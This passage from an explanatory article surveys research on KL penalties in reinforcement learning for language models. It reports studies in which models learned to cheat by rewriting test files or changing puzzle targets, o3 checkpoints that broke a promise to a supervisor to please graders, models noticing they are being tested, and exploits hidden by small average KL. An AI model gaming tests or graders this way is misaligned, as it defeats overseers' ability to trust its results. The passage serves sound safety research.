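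Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also expose a model to an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can pass by changing the target or making the test always report success. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and never used that check as a reward.

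The researchers first ran reinforcement learning on eight models as released. Two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. This is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions that passed were cheats.

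The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero, and most learned to cheat within 100 steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had not cheated before ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85% when it sampled at random. Some models gave up correct solutions and cheated instead. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still didn't learn to cheat, so a few examples aren't enough to make every model learn it.

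The kind of cheating also points to the fine-tuning. When the Qwen2.5 model cheated, it almost always rewrote the test file, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach, and never rewrote the test file.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much less the KL penalty protects against an exploit when the reference policy already cheats. Suppose a puzzle can be passed only by cheating, passing earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy cheats 1.2% of the time, as often as the demonstrations. At the optimum, cheating makes up half of all responses when β is about 0.23. For an exploit that starts at one in a million, β has to fall to 0.072 before cheating is that common. Keeping the more familiar exploit below half of responses therefore takes a penalty about three times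 as strong.

The KL penalty usually compares the model with its state just before reinforcement learning, when it has already learned from any bad demonstrations in the fine-tuning data. A copy from before fine-tuning would give the cheating a lower probability, so the penalty would discourage it more, but it would also discourage everything useful the model learned in fine-tuning.

In further tests with 2,000 demonstrations, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share that cheated from 5% to 20%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended up cheating about 80% of the time regardless of the share, though it took longer to get there when the share was smaller. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size settled at about 19% with the smallest share and about 50% with the larger ones. The starting frequency of an exploit can thus affect how quickly it becomes more common, how common it gets, or both. Golechha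 and colleagues had deliberately used this effect when they taught Olmo about exploits through synthetic documents before reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning make models care about the grader?

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, and could then find exploits that neither its starting point nor its training had made familiar. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. A simple game-playing program can still reward hack, by exploiting its score, without any concept of a grader.

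The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set said that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The difference between the copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader. OpenAI explains that the documents need to name an opposing authority because documents about a grader's favorite coding style might otherwise just bring that style to mind.

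They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward completion, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little.

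OpenAI hasn't published the KL settings for o3, so we can't link the result to a missing penalty. Olmo 3 allows a partial check because its recipe is known and its checkpoints are public. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the finding on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear.

Leaving out the KL penalty is therefore probably not enough to make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. The only evidence comes from one training-course project on one family of models. Olmo also differs from o3 in more than its recipe. It had been through preference training before RLVR, which could have changed how it weighs satisfying a grader against helping a user, and OpenAI may have trained o3 with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. A model also has to understand that graders exist and what they might reward before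 its beliefs about them can influence its actions.

Longer training could change the answer even for Olmo. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, compares the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with its successor, Olmo 3.1, which had the same earlier training and about three more weeks of RLVR. Statements that it was being tested appeared roughly twice as often in Olmo 3.1's output. A reward-seeking model would need to be able to notice tests, though having this ability doesn't mean that a model is trying to please the grader.

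## How far training moves a model by itself

Without a KL penalty (β = 0), nothing in the objective keeps a model near its starting point, yet reinforcement learning often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. A likely reason is that the model learns from its own responses. Each update makes some of those responses more likely and others less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train a model on text it would almost never have written.

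### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by teaching a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model one new skill at a time: mathematics, chemistry or using software tools. Their GRPO runs rewarded success and had no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated skills, such as common sense, general knowledge and coding.

GRPO improved the new skill and barely changed scores on the old tests. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the new skill but made the old ones worse, most sharply in mathematics. The researchers found the same difference in a robot-control model that had learned to pick up a can and then had to learn to open and close drawers.

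The researchers needed many more runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a small image task. They first trained a three-layer network to recognize pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. The network answered the digit questions by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

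The KL between the original and trained networks, measured only on digits, predicted this loss with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve explained 96% of the variation between runs. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL was weaker, with an R² of 0.71.

This is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from the usual penalty. The usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well on the image task, with an R² of 0.93.

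Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the KL small. They trained the language model on chemistry with four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | Uses wrong answers | KL and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model being trained | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |

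The difference came from training on the model's own current responses, not from learning from wrong answers. But supervised fine-tuning can do even better with the right data. On the image task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. A network trained on those labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

The explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues is that many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. When success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the closest policy that always succeeds is the original with its failures removed and its successes kept in the same proportions. That policy is also the optimum under a tiny KL penalty. They prove that, under idealized conditions, training reaches the closest successful policy without any penalty.

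If real training did the same, an honest solution that started out 100,000 times as common as an exploit would stay 100,000 times as common, even at β = 0. But the proof assumes that each update fits the accepted responses almost perfectly, and that the possible policies have a simple mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, for example, exploits and honest solutions started out equally common, but the exploits took over.

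The result does not protect against reward hacking when an exploit is the only way to earn the reward, because the closest policy that always earns the reward must then always use the exploit.

### Forgetting with and without the penalty

The runs in *RL's Razor* show that models can keep their old skills without a KL penalty, but they don't show whether a penalty would have helped. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared training with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). The experiments trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

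Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to how much the models learned or forgot, except for Llama trained on instruction following. Yoon, Seo and colleagues found reward hacking in this kind of training, but Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't look for exploits.

The choice between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's Countdown solutions raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO with the KL penalty raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points and left the other scores about the same.

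Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. Using only correct responses from the original model wasn't enough to achieve this. The result supports Shenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that training a model on its current responses protects its old skills.

Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL determines forgetting. Across their models and tasks, KL and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. A small Qwen model trained on its own earlier responses to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. The same model trained on a larger model's responses had a KL of 9.2 but lost only 11.9 points. A small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO reached a KL of 70.6 without losing any points.

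They also simulated training with simple bell-shaped distributions, one for the old skills and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning preserved the old skills when the model's initial attempts were fairly close to the new task's solutions, but the model began to forget those skills when its attempts started farther away. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect old skills less when a task requires very unfamiliar behavior.

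### A training curve at β = 0

The OLMo-2 run in Lambert's RLHF Book lecture applied GRPO directly to the base model, with no KL penalty and no prior supervised fine-tuning. The KL rose and then fluctuated, while the reward from the answer checker increased.

Lambert calls this a healthy shape and says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The curve may level off because GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt once every response in the group is correct. A single KL curve doesn't show which behaviors changed or on which prompts.

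### Rare solutions can disappear

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that models lose old skills and produce less varied solutions both with the usual KL penalty and without one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on a different set of database questions called Spider, and on mathematics.

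The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "One answer" means the model always chose its most likely next token. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
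| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Their alternative | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The Spider results may explain why these findings look so different from those in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, which measured ordinary accuracy. No method reduced the model's accuracy on Spider when it gave one answer per question. But the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts fell by 13 to 17 percentage points after GRPO, DAPO or training with the usual penalty. The model still gave its most likely solutions but had stopped producing many of the rarer ones.

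With a coefficient of 0.01, the usual KL penalty helped on Bird but did worse than no penalty on mathematics. With a coefficient above 0.02, the model learned less than it did with DAPO. The losses did not occur when Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on mathematics; its average score with many attempts rose under every method.

Their alternative penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π). Before training, the original model answers each problem eight times. If at least six answers are correct, the problem is used only for rehearsal, in which training keeps one of the model's original correct answers likely. The other problems are used for ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. A version based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, gave similar results.

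Even a small rehearsal set helped. When Li and colleagues limited it to problems the model had solved in all eight attempts, about 8% of the data, the Jensen–Shannon version solved 87.2% of Spider problems within 16 attempts.

The direction of the KL may not be the main reason for the improvement, because GRPO's usual k3 penalty already works in that direction on average. Unlike the usual penalty, the alternative uses complete answers from the original model and applies only to problems the model can already solve.

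This design preserves skills but leaves room for reward hacking, because it applies no penalty on problems the model usually fails. These are the problems where an exploit is most likely to be the only successful attempt. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often their models used exploits.

### Reasoning that became hard to read

A KL penalty should prevent unreadable reasoning relatively easily, as it should other strange text. The best-known examples of such reasoning come from models trained with different methods, and none comes from a comparison of the same model trained at two values of β.

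R1-Zero mixed languages at β = 0.001. OpenAI's o3 wrote much stranger reasoning. A LessWrong discussion called *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." A commenter there doubts that efficiency explains this style, since the phrase repeats a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in training rewarded humanlike writing. That would fit a missing or weak KL penalty, but OpenAI hasn't published o3's β.

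R1, which DeepSeek apparently also trained at β = 0.001, is a weaker example than it first seemed. The researcher Jozdien had reported that R1's reasoning on difficult science questions was often illegible. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different company hosting the model, and the average illegibility score, assigned by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in Jozdien's paper.

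R1 also answered more questions correctly with the new host, which suggests that the original host had set up the model badly. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper didn't support some of its claims. However, the readable reasoning isn't evidence that the KL penalty worked, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on readable examples and rewarded it for staying in one language.

### Safety after training on mathematics and code

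Reinforcement learning could also weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon, argue that RLVR largely avoids this. Their theory assumes a KL penalty and a model that reaches the best policy under it. They divide possible responses into token paths, each with a fixed chance of success g and of being safe s. The average safety of the responses then changes by no more than

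|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

with both averages taken under the original model. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all.

Independence between s and g is plausible when the task is mathematics and the safety question is whether the model helps with a crime. It fails when the unsafe behavior is an exploit, such as tampering with tests, because the tampering both makes the response unsafe and lets it succeed.

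Cho and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't need independence, but it is loose. Suppose each path either always passes or always fails, and β is tiny. If the original model passes with probability p, the bound on the change in safety is √(1/p − 1), which exceeds 1 when p is below one half. Safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound adds no information for tasks that the model usually fails.

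In their experiments, the average rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR but was 24.8 points higher in two models that had learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rates for the two instruction-tuned models they trained with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.0001 and a 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
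|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (varied harmful requests) | 14.3% | 17.1% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Hate speech | 10.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Controversial topics | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Physical safety | 27.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Other harmful questions | 14.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

Most of these changes are small, and the tests other than BeaverTails have only 40 to 178 prompts. BeaverTails has 1,000, and the larger model's harmful response rate on it rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too much to be sampling noise. This rise is hard to see in the overall average, partly because that average also includes a mathematics model whose rate on BeaverTails fell from 62.6% to 52.6% with one algorithm and to 38.0% with another.

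The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. The two fine-tuned models solved 53% and 60% of problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, up from 13%. RLVR raised the same starting model's score only to 17%, so the model's safety may have changed less because training changed the whole model less. Cho and colleagues didn't train a version at β = 0, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

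### Small average drift and large local changes

Average KL can hide reward hacking in the same way. Suppose an exploit works on only 1% of training prompts, and training raises its probability on those prompts from one in a million to 90%. The KL on those prompts is about 12.1 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.12 nats if nothing else changes.

A harmless change of style could produce the same average KL. If a model originally chose equally between two opening phrases and now uses one of them 74% of the time on every prompt, its KL is also about 0.12 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting using KL in the opposite direction, which is even less sensitive to the exploit. It is about 2.3 nats on the affected prompts and 0.023 nats on average.

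The exploit would barely show up in the reward curve or in tests of old skills. If the model had previously earned nothing on the affected prompts, its average reward would rise by only 0.009. A model could therefore stay close to its starting point on average, keep its old skills and still use the exploit almost every time it could.

With a fixed β, the objective weighs reward against KL on each prompt, so the penalty isn't diluted in this way. At β = 0.1, the penalty on an affected prompt would still outweigh the reward from the exploit, however rare such prompts were. A controller that adjusts β to reach a target average KL, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, would hardly respond to an extra 0.12 nats.

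Training can also change some parts of a response more than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards a model when its final answer matches the most common answer among its own samples. Because the KL penalty applies to each token, changing the whole chain of reasoning incurs a large penalty, while changing only the answer incurs a fairly small one. The paper argues that this encourages a model to settle on one answer while its reasoning stays close to the original.

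Developers could look for local changes by recording KL for each prompt and examining the largest values. This would work best for short responses, because harmless changes in wording could easily add more than 12 nats in a long chain of reasoning. For long responses, developers would also need to read the text or check it with a test the model wasn't trained on.
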